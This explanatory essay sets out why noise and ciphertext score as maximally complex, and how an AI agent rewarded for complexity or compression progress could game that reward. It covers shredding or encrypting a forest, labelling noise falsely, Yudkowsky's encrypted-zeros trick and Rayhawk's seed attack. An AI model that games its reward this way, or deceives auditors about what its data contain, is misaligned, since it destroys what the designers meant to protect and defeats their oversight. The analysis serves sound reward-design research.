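# Why random noise and encrypted data score as maximally complex, and whether measures of structure can be faked

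## Why entropy and Kolmogorov complexity are highest for noise

Shannon entropy and Kolmogorov complexity are the two standard measures of the amount of information in data. Claude Shannon introduced entropy in 1948 as part of a theory of communication. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently developed Kolmogorov complexity in the 1960s, according to Grünwald and Vitányi's *Algorithmic Information Theory* (2008). Both measure roughly how many binary digits, or bits, it takes to write the data down without loss. Both are highest for data with no pattern at all, such as a record of coin tosses, so data with a high score is not necessarily complex in the everyday sense that a rainforest is more complex than a car park.

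The mistake has serious consequences once a system acts on the number. Suppose the designers of an AI agent worry that it will flatten its surroundings while pursuing a narrow task. They add a term to its reward (the number that training pushes the agent to increase) for keeping the surroundings complex. Sensors record a forest as a long string of bits, a program computes the string's complexity, and the reward rises and falls with the result.

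*How to Pick Strawberries Safely* (Buckley, O’Hare and Collier, 2022) proposes rewarding an agent for visual complexity, in the hope that the agent would respect the economy and ecology around it. The proposal responds to Elon Musk's "Strawberry Picker" thought experiment, in which a machine levels cities to plant more strawberries. The paper rejects Kolmogorov complexity as the measure because it is higher for a picture of random noise than for a picture of a living system, so an agent maximizing it could increase its reward by replacing a forest with noise.

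### Shannon entropy

Entropy belongs to a source, meaning anything that emits symbols with known probabilities. An outcome x with probability p(x) carries −log₂ p(x) bits, so rare outcomes carry more than common ones. The entropy H is the average over all outcomes:

H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Each side of a fair coin carries −log₂ ½ = 1 bit, so the average is also 1 bit. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, heads carries 0.152 bits and tails 3.32 bits, so H = 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 0.469 bits. A million tosses come to 1,000,000 bits for the fair coin and 469,000 for the biased one.

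By Shannon's source coding theorem, restated in *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026), no lossless code can compress a known source below its entropy on average. For example, one code groups coin tosses in pairs and writes two heads as 0, heads-tails as 10, tails-heads as 110 and two tails as 111. For the biased coin, this code averages 1.29 bits per pair, or 0.645 per toss, and codes for longer blocks approach the coin's entropy of 0.469. For the fair coin, the same code averages 2.25 bits per pair, more than the 2 bits needed to write the tosses out directly. A code saves bits only when some outcomes are more likely than others. A fair coin's outcomes are equally likely, so no two-sided coin has a higher entropy.

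Entropy is awkward as a reward term because it gives no score to a single string. Grünwald and Vitányi point out in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2004) that a source with only two possible messages has an entropy of at most one bit, however intricate the messages are, even if one of them is a complete survey of the forest. Kolmogorov raised the same problem, writing that the probabilistic definition suits a stream of congratulatory telegrams but that it was not clear to him how to apply it to a novel. A particular forest is more like the novel, since it is also a single object.

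### Kolmogorov complexity and the counting argument

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and halts. A string of 10,000 ones has a tiny K, since a short loop prints it and the count takes only 14 bits. The first million binary digits of π also have a tiny K, because a short program generates them, even though they look patternless.

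Program length depends on the programming language, but the values of K in any two languages differ by at most a constant that is the same for every string x. For example, putting a Java compiler written in LISP in front of the shortest Java program that prints x gives a LISP program that prints x. K measured in LISP therefore exceeds K measured in Java by at most the length of the compiler, and the same argument works in reverse. The constant can dominate K for short strings, so Grünwald and Vitányi call the theory "inherently asymptotic". It matters little for strings of a million bits, provided one uses the same reasonably compact reference machine throughout.

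The Kolmogorov complexity K of an n-bit string can be at most slightly more than n, because a program can always quote the string in full and print it. Such a program needs n bits for the string and a few dozen more to mark where the quotation ends. Counting alone proves that almost every string has a K close to this maximum.

At most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ − 1 programs are shorter than n − c bits, and each prints at most one string. Since there are 2ⁿ strings of length n, fewer than one in 2ᶜ has a program more than c bits shorter than itself. Fewer than one string in a million can therefore be shortened by more than 20 bits, and fewer than one in 10³⁰ by more than 100. Among million-bit strings, fewer than one in 10³⁰¹⁰ can be shortened by more than one percent.

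A fair coin picks every string of a given length with the same probability, so these shares are also probabilities. A record of a million tosses is almost certainly incompressible: its shortest program is about as long as the record itself. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, draw out a consequence that entropy cannot express. A fair coin produces 0101010101 exactly as often as 1001011100, yet there is an objective sense in which the latter is more random, namely that it has no discernible pattern for a program to use. (With strings this short, the choice of machine would really decide the matter; at a million bits it would not.)

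The counting argument applies to any code from which a reader can recover the original, so a cleverer description language does not help. Any regularity that a program can use, such as a repeated motif or a growth rule shared by ten thousand trees, shortens the program and lowers the string's score, so the highest-scoring strings have no such regularity. Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008), in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth*, object that strings of coin tosses have very large K but "do not carry any interesting structure at all". Several later measures that score noise low start from this objection.

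Entropy and K agree on all this, although entropy describes sources and K describes strings. The record of n tosses of a coin with entropy H has a K of about n × H, so a million tosses of the nine-in-ten coin come to roughly 469,000 bits by either measure. More generally, expected values of K typically match the corresponding entropies, as *Revisiting entropy and entropy-related magnitudes of a symbolic sequence and their estimation* (2026) notes. Moving from entropy to K lets the designers score their one forest, but noise still scores highest.

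### No program computes K

The designers also cannot calculate K. Suppose a 50,000-bit program could calculate it for every string. With a few more lines, the program could run through all strings in order and print the first one whose K is at least 1,000,000. This longer program would be only a little over 50,000 bits, but it would print a string that, by definition, no program shorter than 1,000,000 bits can print. That is a contradiction, so the original 50,000-bit program cannot exist.

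Brute-force search gives only an upper bound on K(x) at any point. It runs every candidate program in parallel for longer and longer, and records the shortest that has printed x so far. Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, shows that this estimate eventually reaches the true value, but that nobody can tell in general when it has, since some shorter program may still be running. He also shows that no computable procedure converges to K from below.

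High Kolmogorov complexity (K) is hard to reward reliably because it can rarely be proved. A short program that outputs a string proves that the string is simple, but there is usually no comparable proof that a string is complex. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that one cannot in general certify a program as the shortest, and Grünwald and Vitányi show that any sound formal system can prove the randomness of only finitely many strings. An auditor might catch an agent overstating K by finding a shorter program, but could almost never confirm that a claim of high K was right.

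In practice, people estimate Kolmogorov complexity (K) with compressors such as gzip. A compressed file together with its decompressor is a program that prints the original, so their combined size is an upper bound on K. Better compressors give tighter bounds. According to *Know Your Limits* (2025), gzip uses 2.58 bits for each byte of Wikipedia text, and methods based on transformers (the neural networks behind language models) use 0.85. At those rates, gzip would compress a million bits of that text to about 322,000 bits, and the transformer would compress it to about 106,000. The text's K is the same in both cases, and is at most slightly higher than the smaller figure.

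*The KoLMogorov Test* (2025), one attempt to search for short programs more directly, asked code-writing language models to write a program that produces a given sequence, and used the program's length as an upper bound on the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. Models from early 2025 did poorly on long sequences.

Vitányi defends the use of ordinary compressors by assuming that natural data contain mainly regularities that a good compressor finds, and no hidden mathematical constructs such as the digits of π. That seems fair for genomes, or for texts written without the compressor in mind. It is a much worse assumption for data from an agent whose reward depends on the size of the compressed file, because the agent can include the digits of π on purpose.

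An agent can fake a high complexity score by exploiting either the estimator or the measure itself. If it fills its surroundings with the digits of π, gzip detects no pattern to remove and gives a huge estimate, although the true K is tiny. Ciphertext, the output of encryption, gets an inflated estimate from gzip for much the same reason. A better estimator could in principle expose either fake. If the agent instead fills its surroundings with the results of coin tosses, it exploits the measure itself, because the huge estimate is correct and better compression won't lower it.

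Better compression makes the second problem worse. A million coin tosses take up a million bits under any compressor, but structured data shrink as the compressor improves. The agent gains about 678,000 bits by replacing a million bits of Wikipedia with noise if the score is computed with gzip, and about 894,000 if it is computed with the transformer.

### Six test files

Six files make it possible to compare measures on the same material. Each is 1,000,000 bits long.

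- The zeros file contains nothing but zeros.
- The coin file records a million tosses of a fair coin.
- The forest file is a survey of a living forest, with a K of 300,000 bits by stipulation.
- The encrypted file is the forest file after encryption with a random 256-bit key. A cipher is a procedure that scrambles a message so that only somebody with the key can feasibly recover it.
- The generator file is the output of a pseudorandom generator with a random 256-bit seed. Such a generator is, in the definition of NIST, the US standards institute, a deterministic algorithm that turns a short random input into a much longer sequence that appears random.
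- The hash file contains about 3,900 values from a SHA-256 hash chain that starts from zero, one value for every billion steps. SHA-256, which NIST's *Secure Hash Standard* (2012) specifies, condenses a message into 256 bits, and a hash chain feeds each result back in as the next message.

The figure of 300,000 bits for the forest is invented but plausible. A real survey would contain a lot of regularity, since bark looks similar from tree to tree and trees of one species branch alike. It would also contain a lot of chance detail, such as where each seed fell. Its K would therefore lie between the extremes, though nobody could compute it exactly.

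A program that prints the zeros file needs only a loop and the number 1,000,000, which takes 20 bits to write, so the file's Kolmogorov complexity is roughly 100 bits. The coin file's is about 1,000,000 bits, by the counting argument. Entropy gives the same ranking where it applies, since a source that always emits zero has an entropy of 0 and a million fair coin tosses have an entropy of 1,000,000 bits. The forest file has no defined entropy without a probability model of forests.

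So the ranking from lowest to highest is zeros, forest, coin tosses. If the agent overwrites the forest file with coin tosses, K rises from 300,000 to about 1,000,000 bits, and the reward more than triples. The random number hardware in an ordinary computer can generate a million bits in well under a second.

Overwriting the file is tampering with the record, and the designers might guard against that with sensors the agent cannot touch. But the agent can still shred the trees and scatter the chips, so that an accurate survey would show no pattern at whatever resolution the sensors have. This takes more work than overwriting a file, but the agent only has to do it once, whereas a living forest needs protection from fire and drought indefinitely. It also takes no skill, because nearly all arrangements of the chips score close to the maximum, and the agent only has to mix them thoroughly.

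Flipping a random one percent of the bits in the forest file can also raise its K, by up to about 81,000 bits, because that much information is needed to specify which bits flipped. An agent that learns by trial and error would therefore not have to try total destruction to discover that damage raises K.

Rewarding the agent for keeping K the same, instead of for raising it, doesn't protect the forest either. Suppose the agent is penalized whenever K rises above or falls below 300,000. It could still destroy the forest and keep its full reward, because a file with 300,000 coin tosses followed by 700,000 zeros also has a K of about 300,000. Some amount of noise will match any value of K.

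### Noise as a goal

Existing agents fail in a similar way. To make an agent explore, researchers often reward it for prediction error. Like −log₂ p(x), prediction error is large when the agent's internal model gave a low probability to what then happened. A television showing static keeps rewarding such an agent, because the next frame never becomes predictable. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, describe how agents with simple rewards of this type get stuck at the source of randomness, and they call robust exploration in its presence an open problem. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) reports a "complete failure" for raw prediction error in a world where some cells are random. The agent rewarded this way ended up with a worse model of that world than an agent that moved at random.

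Those agents sought out noise to look at, and nobody had asked them to preserve anything. Extending that result to agents rewarded for complexity is an inference, though a small one. Buckley and colleagues tested an entropy reward for an agent's surroundings in a base-building game, scoring the number of distinct pixel values on the screen. In the longer games, it sped up learning compared with a reward for survival alone. This is weak evidence of safety because the agent could only choose which unit to send into battle, and the game drew the picture, so the agent had no way to make noise.

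The physicist Max Tegmark considered the question on a larger scale. Tegmark (2014), in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, asked what a superintelligent AI could maximize if its goal had to be a rigorously definable property of the arrangement of particles in the universe. Entropy is the first candidate, and he drops it at once. A closed system evolves towards maximum entropy by itself, and in the absence of gravity this ends in heat death, where everything is "boringly uniform and un-changing". He then lists five other quantities:

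- the fraction of all matter that has the form of a particular organism, such as humans or *E. coli*;
- "causal entropy", a proxy for future opportunities;
- the AI's ability to predict the future;
- the computational capacity of the universe;
- the amount of consciousness in the universe.

He does not recommend any of these. He concludes that nobody has yet found a final goal for the universe that appears both definable and desirable.

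Heat death is uniform at coarse resolution and noisy at fine resolution. A record of only the gas's temperature and density has the same values everywhere, so it compresses to almost nothing, like the zeros file. A record of every molecule's position looks like the coin file. Tegmark's objection is about the coarse record, while the problem with K appears in the fine one.

Tegmark's 2014 list does not include algorithmic complexity, another name for K. He added it when he repeated the exercise in *Life 3.0* (2017), defining it as "how many bits are needed to describe" the universe. The addition is odd because he dismisses entropy, which gives very similar results for noise.

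The forum essay *Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation* argues that a superintelligence would preserve humanity as a scarce source of complexity to learn from. One objection on the same page is that "some carefully designed chaotic mechanism" might serve it better. The essay is about complexity in which an observer can find and compress patterns, so plain noise would not qualify. But a reward based on K would count plain noise, so the mechanism would not need careful design.

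## How encrypted data differ from noise

Encrypted data, like noise, have the highest possible complexity by every estimate that anyone can feasibly compute. Their Kolmogorov complexity is usually below the maximum, however, because a program can print an encrypted file by generating the original and encrypting it.

### The true complexity of a ciphertext

One program that prints the encrypted file contains the shortest program for the forest file (300,000 bits), the 256-bit key and the code of the cipher. It makes the forest file, encrypts it and prints the result. In general,

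K(ciphertext) ≤ K(plaintext) + key length + c

where the plaintext is the message before encryption and c is roughly the length of the cipher's code. For a standard cipher a few thousand bits of code are probably enough, and c is the same for every message and key. Leaving it aside, the encrypted file has a K of at most about 300,256 bits. gzip reports about 1,000,000, and so does every better compressor.

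Encryption can't lower K by much either. Anyone with the ciphertext and the key can recover the plaintext, so K(plaintext) is at most K(ciphertext) plus 256 bits for the key plus the length of the decryption code. The encrypted file's K is therefore within a percent or two of the forest's.

The generator file is much simpler because a program that prints it needs only the 256-bit seed and the generator's code, so its K is a few hundred bits plus that code. A cipher can serve as a generator by encrypting predictable input. Finzi and colleagues give the example of JAX, a software library for machine learning, which makes random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key. A cipher that works on 128-bit blocks would fill the generator file by encrypting the numbers from 1 to 7,813. Many ciphers encrypt a message by producing such a stream and flipping each message bit where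 the stream has a 1. Encrypting the zeros file this way gives the stream itself, so the result looks exactly like the generator file.

| File | K in bits | Size under a good compressor |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | about 100 | tiny |
| Generator | 256 plus the generator's code | about 1,000,000 |
| Hash | the code of SHA-256 and a loop | about 1,000,000 |
| Forest | 300,000 | 300,000 or more |
| Encrypted | about 300,256 plus the cipher's code | about 1,000,000 |
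| Coin | about 1,000,000 | about 1,000,000 |

### The one-time pad

The bound on K is useless when the key is as long as the message, as it is in the one-time pad. The sender tosses a fair coin for each bit of the message and flips the bit if the coin lands heads. The list of tosses is the key, or pad, and the receiver needs a copy to flip the bits back.

A one-time pad makes each bit of the ciphertext 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the other bits and of the message. By the counting argument, a forest encrypted this way almost certainly has a K of about 1,000,000, and so do a million encrypted zeros.

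The forest can still be recovered from the ciphertext and the pad together, and the pair has a K of about 1,300,000 bits. But the ciphertext alone reveals nothing about it except its length. Unlimited computing power would not help, because some pad would have turned any other million-bit message into the same ciphertext.

With unlimited computing power, someone could recover the forest from a file encrypted with a 256-bit key. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible keys, or about 10⁷⁷, and a wrong one almost certainly decrypts the file to gibberish, so a computer could try them all and keep the result that compresses. At a billion billion keys per second, this would take about 4 × 10⁵¹ years. The encrypted file therefore contains the forest mathematically, although nobody without the key can get it out.

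### The entropy of a ciphertext

Entropy has the same gap between the true value and the estimate. If the message and the key together determine the ciphertext, the source of ciphertexts can't have more entropy than the sources of messages and keys combined:

H(ciphertexts) ≤ H(messages) + H(keys)

The generator has no message, only a random seed, so the entropy is at most 256 bits. Spread over the 125,000 bytes of the file, that is 0.002 bits per byte. Estimating entropy from byte frequencies gives almost the full 8 bits per byte, because each of the 256 possible bytes occurs about 488 times. A longer file makes the error larger, because the estimate gets closer to 8 while the true entropy per byte falls towards zero. Counting single bytes gives the right answer only if the bytes are independent, and here they all depend on one short seed.

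The bound also shows how far entropy and K can differ. A source that always encrypts the same forest file, each time with a fresh 256-bit key, has an entropy of at most 256 bits, because it can produce at most 2²⁵⁶ ciphertexts. Yet a typical ciphertext has a K of about 300,000 bits. With a one-time pad, the source's entropy would be 1,000,000 bits, and the entropy estimated from byte counts would be correct.

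### Why no compressor finds the short program

Cryptographers have a precise definition of data that look random. Let G be a quick procedure that stretches a seed of k bits into n bits. Let D be a test that reads n bits and answers 1 if it finds something suspicious. G is a pseudorandom generator if, for every test D that runs in polynomial time,

| Pr[D(G(s)) = 1] − Pr[D(u) = 1] | is negligible,

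where s is a random seed and u is a record of n fair coin tosses. "Polynomial time" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of k. "Negligible" means that the gap shrinks faster than one divided by any fixed power of k. The definition is about what happens as seeds grow, so strictly speaking it doesn't cover a seed of exactly 256 bits. For a fixed length, cryptographers ask instead that no attack does much better than trying the seeds one by one.

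A compressor can also serve as a test D, which outputs 1 whenever the compressor shortens a file by more than 20 bits, counting the decompressor as part of the compressed file. For coin tosses this happens less than once in a million files. If it happened regularly for generator files, the gap would be close to 1, and G would not be a pseudorandom generator. The same argument works for ciphers. It also applies to the transformer-based compressors of the previous section, which work by predicting the next symbol. Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that a generator passes all polynomial-time tests if and only if no polynomial-time predictor can guess its next bit noticeably better than chance.

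A test with unlimited time could tell a generator file from a coin file by running the generator on every seed and checking whether the file appears. A generator file would always appear, and a coin file would appear with probability at most 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁷⁴⁴.

Pseudorandom generators depend on one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. More exactly, a function f is one-way if a polynomial-time algorithm can compute it, but every such algorithm has only a negligible chance, given f(x) for a random x, of finding any input that f maps to the same output. A generator that stretches its seed enough is itself an example, since anyone who could work back from the output to a seed could also recognize the output. Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, note that one-way functions exist if and only if pseudorandom generators do, and that the same goes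 for secure encryption with a shared key. (The one-time pad is the exception here, since it needs no such assumption.)

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems are much harder to solve than their solutions are to check. Whether P ≠ NP was still an open question in late November 2026, according to *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous to publish* (Basu and Sabin, 2026). Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not be enough to show that one-way functions exist, because it would show only that some instances of a problem are hard, whereas a one-way function has to be hard to reverse for nearly all random inputs.

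*The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes the disproof of a well-known assumption of this type, that the hardest cases of Boolean satisfiability (finding values that make a logical formula true) take exponential time. Cook reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that Anthropic and OpenAI both posted disproofs in October and that a simpler one followed within a month. One-way functions can still exist without the hypothesis, because a problem can be infeasible without taking fully exponential time. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but they urged a faster move to NIST's post-quantum standards. Those standards replace methods for exchanging keys and signing messages, so the weaknesses probably do not lie in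 ciphers of the kind that produced the encrypted file.

Those ciphers have held up better. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) presents a new attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used of them. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (2026), the cryptographer Aumasson explains that the attack reaches 7 of the 10 rounds of scrambling in AES-128 and poses no threat to the full cipher. He thinks the model's failure to find a stronger attack may be more significant. In December, Meta extended a statistical test, a real-life example of D, to four rounds of a weakened version of the cipher AEGIS-128L. The test needs 65,536 encryptions, and Meta found no weakness in the full-strength version, according to EconoTimes' *Meta AI research extends tests of weakened AEGIS-128L cipher*.

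A successful attack on AES would not help the designers of a complexity reward much. Their compressor could then detect a forest encrypted with AES, but the agent could switch to another cipher or to coin tosses.

### Limiting the running time does not help

Someone without the seed can't feasibly find the short program for the generator file, so one might hope to exclude that program by limiting computing time. Time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, written Kᵗ(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x within a time limit t, usually a polynomial in the length of x.

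The time limit hardly changes the generator file's score. The generator is fast, so a program consisting of the seed and the generator's code runs within any reasonable limit, and Kᵗ is still only 256 bits plus the length of the code. The limit applies only to the program's running time, and the hard part is finding the program without the seed.

The hash file also has a short program, but that program has to compute about 3.9 trillion hashes one after another, which takes days on an ordinary processor. With a limit of one second, the file's Kᵗ is therefore about 1,000,000 bits, unless someone finds a shortcut. The time limit raises Kᵗ for a file whose short program is slow, but not for one whose short program is fast but hidden.

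Liu and Pass proved that one-way functions, and therefore encryption, are possible if and only if Kᵗ is "mildly hard-on-average". This means that, for some polynomial p, every efficient algorithm gets Kᵗ wrong for at least a fraction 1/p(n) of all n-bit strings. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) describes such hardness as meaning that efficient procedures cannot reliably recover this description information from the input alone.

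The theorem is about exact values of K, but a reward needs only a rough estimate. For nearly all strings of length n, always answering "n" would be nearly right. *On one-way functions and the average time complexity of almost-optimal compression* (2024) shows that one-way functions exist if and only if there is some efficient way to generate strings that are hard, on average, to compress to almost their true K. The agent chooses what it puts in its surroundings, so it can choose strings generated this way. An estimator that works well on every forest ever surveyed might therefore still fail on what the agent makes.

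Time limits also break a symmetry of ordinary K, under which describing a seed and then the file made from it takes about as many bits as describing the file and then the seed. For the generator file, both orders take 256 bits plus some code, since a program with unlimited time can find the seed by searching. Under a time limit, describing the seed first still takes 256 bits plus code. Describing the file first takes that much for the file alone, and then up to another 256 bits for the seed, because no quick program can work out the seed from the file. According to *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024), Longpré and Mocas showed in 1993 that this symmetry fails for time-bounded complexity if one-way functions exist.

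### Cryptic objects

In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, the physicist Charles Bennett calls an object cryptic if it is computationally difficult to find a program of nearly minimal size that outputs it. The generator file is cryptic if the generator is secure. The coin file isn't, because a program that quotes it in full is already nearly minimal and is easy to write. Bennett also says that in an encryption system secure only against limited computing power, the plaintext should be cryptic relative to the ciphertext.

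The generator file is compressible, unlike the coin file. No feasible test can detect this difference, because a secure generator's output cannot feasibly be distinguished from coin tosses. An auditor could be sure that such a file is compressible only after someone handed over the seed. This hidden compressibility would also be an odd property to reward, since encrypting a blank page is enough to produce it.

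Suppose the designers somehow had a machine that reported the true K. It would give the generator file a low score, but the encrypted forest would still score about as high as the living one, and the coin file would score higher than either. The machine might also score real forests too low. Bennett imagines a history of the earth in which pseudorandom choices replace every chance event. He writes that the organisms in that world would have very little Kolmogorov complexity, since a short program could generate the whole history. If the pseudorandom choices were good enough, no feasible test would distinguish that world's forests from ours, yet their K would be far lower.

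### Encryption as a way to cheat

An agent that encrypts the forest cheats differently from one that replaces it with noise. Encryption is reversible, so the agent can truthfully say that it has lost no information.

Conditional complexity measures this difference. K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input. After the agent overwrites the forest file with coin tosses, K(forest | what is left) is about 300,000 bits, so all the information in the file is lost. If the agent encrypts the file instead, this value is at most 256 bits for the key plus the length of the cipher's code, or just the length of the code if the agent keeps the key. A penalty for lost information would therefore stop the agent from overwriting the file with noise but not from encrypting it. A penalty for changes in K wouldn't stop encryption either, because encryption hardly changes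 K.

Encrypting a million bits takes an ordinary processor less than a millisecond. Doing something similar to the forest itself takes more work. The agent could survey the forest, fell it, and store an encrypted copy of the survey on the cleared land. Or it could cut everything into small blocks and shuffle them using a 256-bit key. A record of the result would look like noise at the scale of the blocks, and a computer with the key could work out where every block had been. But the blocks would not grow, hold water or shelter birds, and moving them back would not revive the trees. The place is a forest because of how its neighbouring parts act on each other. K does not measure this, and a rearrangement that a short program can perform and undo barely changes K.

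Deleting the key in practice destroys the whole record, but it leaves the file unchanged, so K and the score stay the same. By the count above, the agent has lost at most 256 bits plus a little code, and the key itself is only about a tenth of a percent of the forest. Keeping the key is also risky, because an agent rewarded for new compressibility could release it when the reward is greatest.

### Encrypted Shakespeare

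One response is to make the score depend on what people know about the data as well as on the data themselves. The LessWrong user Dmytry suggests this in *complexity based moral values*, a post arguing that much of common-sense morality rests on an intuitive notion of complexity. The post gets around the high Kolmogorov complexity of random data by assigning low complexity to data we classify as random numbers. Encrypted volumes of Shakespeare get a higher complexity because "we are told what it is", even though we could not distinguish them from random data in practice.

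K ranks encrypted plays below the same number of coin tosses, which is the reverse of Dmytry's order. Dmytry's order is closer to what most people would want, but as a reward it depends entirely on the honesty of whoever describes the data. If the agent writes a million coin tosses and labels them "forest, encrypted", no feasible test of the file will show that the label is false, and the agent needs to add only that one false sentence to plain noise.

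The obvious safeguard is to ask the agent for the key. This works well with a 256-bit key, because there are far too few such keys for one of them to turn a file of coin tosses into a forest by luck. It fails if the agent is allowed to claim a one-time pad, which is a key as long as the data. The agent can invent a forest, compare it with the coin file bit by bit, and present the list of differences as the pad, which then decrypts the file into the invented forest. A key is therefore evidence only if it is much shorter than what it reveals. For the same reason, a short key might serve as proof that a record survives.

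A lost key is a harder case for the proposal. Someone who knows that a file is encrypted Shakespeare still knows it after the last copy of the key is gone, so the file should keep its high score. But nobody can read the plays from it any more, so it is as useless as a record of coin tosses. If the score is meant to fall when the key is lost, then it measures whether people can read the plays, not the complexity of the ciphertext.

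In the comments on *Complexity based moral values*, Dmytry suggests that noise scores low because we don't care about its exact content, so we mentally compress it into the words "random data". That seems right as psychology, but it applies equally to the ciphertext. Encrypting Shakespeare with a different key would change about half the ciphertext's bits, and this wouldn't matter to his readers.

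Another commenter, lukstafi, says that pursuing complexity, taken at face value, would mean pursuing entropy. Dmytry agrees and adds that heating a person to the highest attainable temperature would maximize entropy. Classifying the result simply as "heat soup" would lower its complexity score, but lukstafi points out that this choice is arbitrary, because one can also invent a complex classification of heat soup flavours. An agent that chooses its own categories can therefore make noise score as complex as it likes.

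## Compression progress and the trick of revealing a key

Noise and ciphertext look the same until somebody reveals the key, which makes the ciphertext easy to compress. Compression progress measures this kind of change by scoring how much better an agent gets at compressing what it has already observed, so data that never become easier to compress score zero.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has worked on this idea since the early 1990s. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) describes an agent that stores everything it observes and spends part of its computing time looking for shorter ways to encode the record. Each time it finds one, it receives a reward proportional to the number of bits saved, which gives it a reason to experiment. Schmidhuber compares this to physics, where Newton's law of gravity is a short piece of code that greatly shortens any record of falling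 apples, and general relativity shortens it further.

### The reward formula

Let h(≤t) be the agent's history up to time t, p(t) its compressor at that time, and C(p, h) the number of bits needed to encode the history h with the compressor p. The reward for the next step is

r(t+1) = C(p(t), h(≤t+1)) − C(p(t+1), h(≤t+1))

Both terms use the same history, so the agent gets no reward for new data alone and has to improve its compressor. In the simplest version, C is the length of the program that reproduces the history. Another version adds the base-2 logarithm of the program's running time, so halving the running time lowers C as much as shortening the program by one bit.

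An agent in a dark room soon compresses its history to almost nothing, so the compressed length is tiny both before and after learning. For an agent watching static, both lengths are huge but equal. The reward is the difference between the two lengths, so it is zero in both situations, and Schmidhuber calls both boring. His first curious agents, in 1990, earned rewards for prediction errors. He switched to rewarding improvements in 1991 because agents that seek errors get stuck on noise.

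The agent therefore gets no reward for the coin file, and none for the zeros file once it knows how to encode zeros. It can get up to 700,000 bits of reward for the forest file, which is a million bits long and has a shortest program of 300,000 bits. To get this reward, the agent would have to learn how trees grow. This ranking is much closer to what the designers want than the ranking by K.

But the agent can earn those 700,000 bits only once. New growth in the forest would mostly follow patterns the agent already knows, plus random detail that it can never compress. So although the reward gives the agent a good reason to study a forest, it gives little reason to preserve it afterward.

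### Encrypting zeros

Schmidhuber presented the idea at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. The New Atlantis (2009), which blogged the talk live, reported his central point that what matters is the change in the number of bits as the learning algorithm improves. In the questions afterwards, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky offered a counterexample. According to Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum*, he suggested that the agent could build objects that generate random keys, encrypt highly regular streams of bits with them, and then reveal the keys.

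Suppose such a device encrypts the zeros file with a 256-bit key and shows the agent the result. The agent can do no better than quote it in full, which takes 1,000,000 bits. Then the device displays the key, and the history grows by 256 bits. The old compressor needs 1,000,256 bits for the ciphertext and the key together. The new one needs 256 bits for the key, about 100 for a program that prints a million zeros, and the code of the cipher. If that code takes 4,000 bits, the reward is

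1,000,256 − (256 + 100 + 4,000) = 995,900 bits.

In the next round the agent already has the cipher's code, so it earns about 999,900 bits from a fresh key. Each round takes a few milliseconds at most, not counting the time to update the agent's compressor. If the device encrypted a forest file that was new to the agent, the agent would earn about 300,000 bits less in the first round, because it would have to store the decrypted file. In later rounds with the same file it would already have a copy, so it would earn about as much as with zeros. The agent therefore never gains by encrypting anything more interesting than zeros.

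In MIRI's *AI Alignment* (2016), a talk at Stanford University whose transcript the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published, Yudkowsky says that this trick "really maxes out" Schmidhuber's utility function. Adding up the formula over the agent's whole life supports him. Most terms cancel, which leaves

total reward = bits needed for each piece of data when it arrived − bits needed for everything at the end.

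A compressor that stores verbatim whatever it can't shorten never needs much more than one bit for each bit of new data. The total reward therefore can't be much larger than the number of bits observed. The agent can get close to that limit only with data that look random at first and later compress to almost nothing. Encrypted zeros come within half a percent of the limit in the first round, so no discovery in physics could yield noticeably more reward per bit observed.

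The trick works only if the agent's compressor can use a key. A neural network trained to predict the next symbol would almost certainly not learn to decrypt AES from seeing the key. Schmidhuber similarly notes that no simple statistical learner predicts the next digit of π better than chance, and that finding the rule requires a search through programs. His early agents, which used neural predictors, were probably too weak to use the trick with a strong cipher. Such an agent could still use a weaker cipher that its compressor can decrypt with the key but not without it.

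The trick also fails if the old compressor can already use the key. If it tried every new 256-bit string as a key to everything in storage, it would encode the longer history as compactly as the new compressor does, and the measured progress would be zero. Designers could build in such a rule, but the agent could then switch to a different cipher or write the key in a form the rule doesn't cover.

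Schmidhuber's agent also gets bored with incompressible data that will apparently stay incompressible. This would steer it away from a stranger's ciphertext, but not from the output of a device it built itself and knows will reveal the key.

How serious the counterexample is depends on what the reward is for. According to Arbital, Schmidhuber proposed compression gain as the best and most moral utility function for an AI. If that is the agent's only goal, the counterexample seems decisive. In the 2008 paper, however, Schmidhuber adds the curiosity reward to an external reward for solving given tasks, and he expressly sets aside the possibility that curiosity is harmful. Such an agent might still neglect its tasks for the device, depending on how the designers weight the two rewards.

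### Rayhawk's seed

Looks describes a version of the attack in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (2010) and credits it to Steve Rayhawk. It uses a pseudorandom generator, the kind of program that made the generator file, to stretch a random seed of n bits into a sequence of 2ⁿ bits. The agent first stores the sequence without knowing the seed, then looks up the seed and uses it to re-encode the sequence. Looks finds that the reward depends on how C counts running time and on which programs the agent can find.

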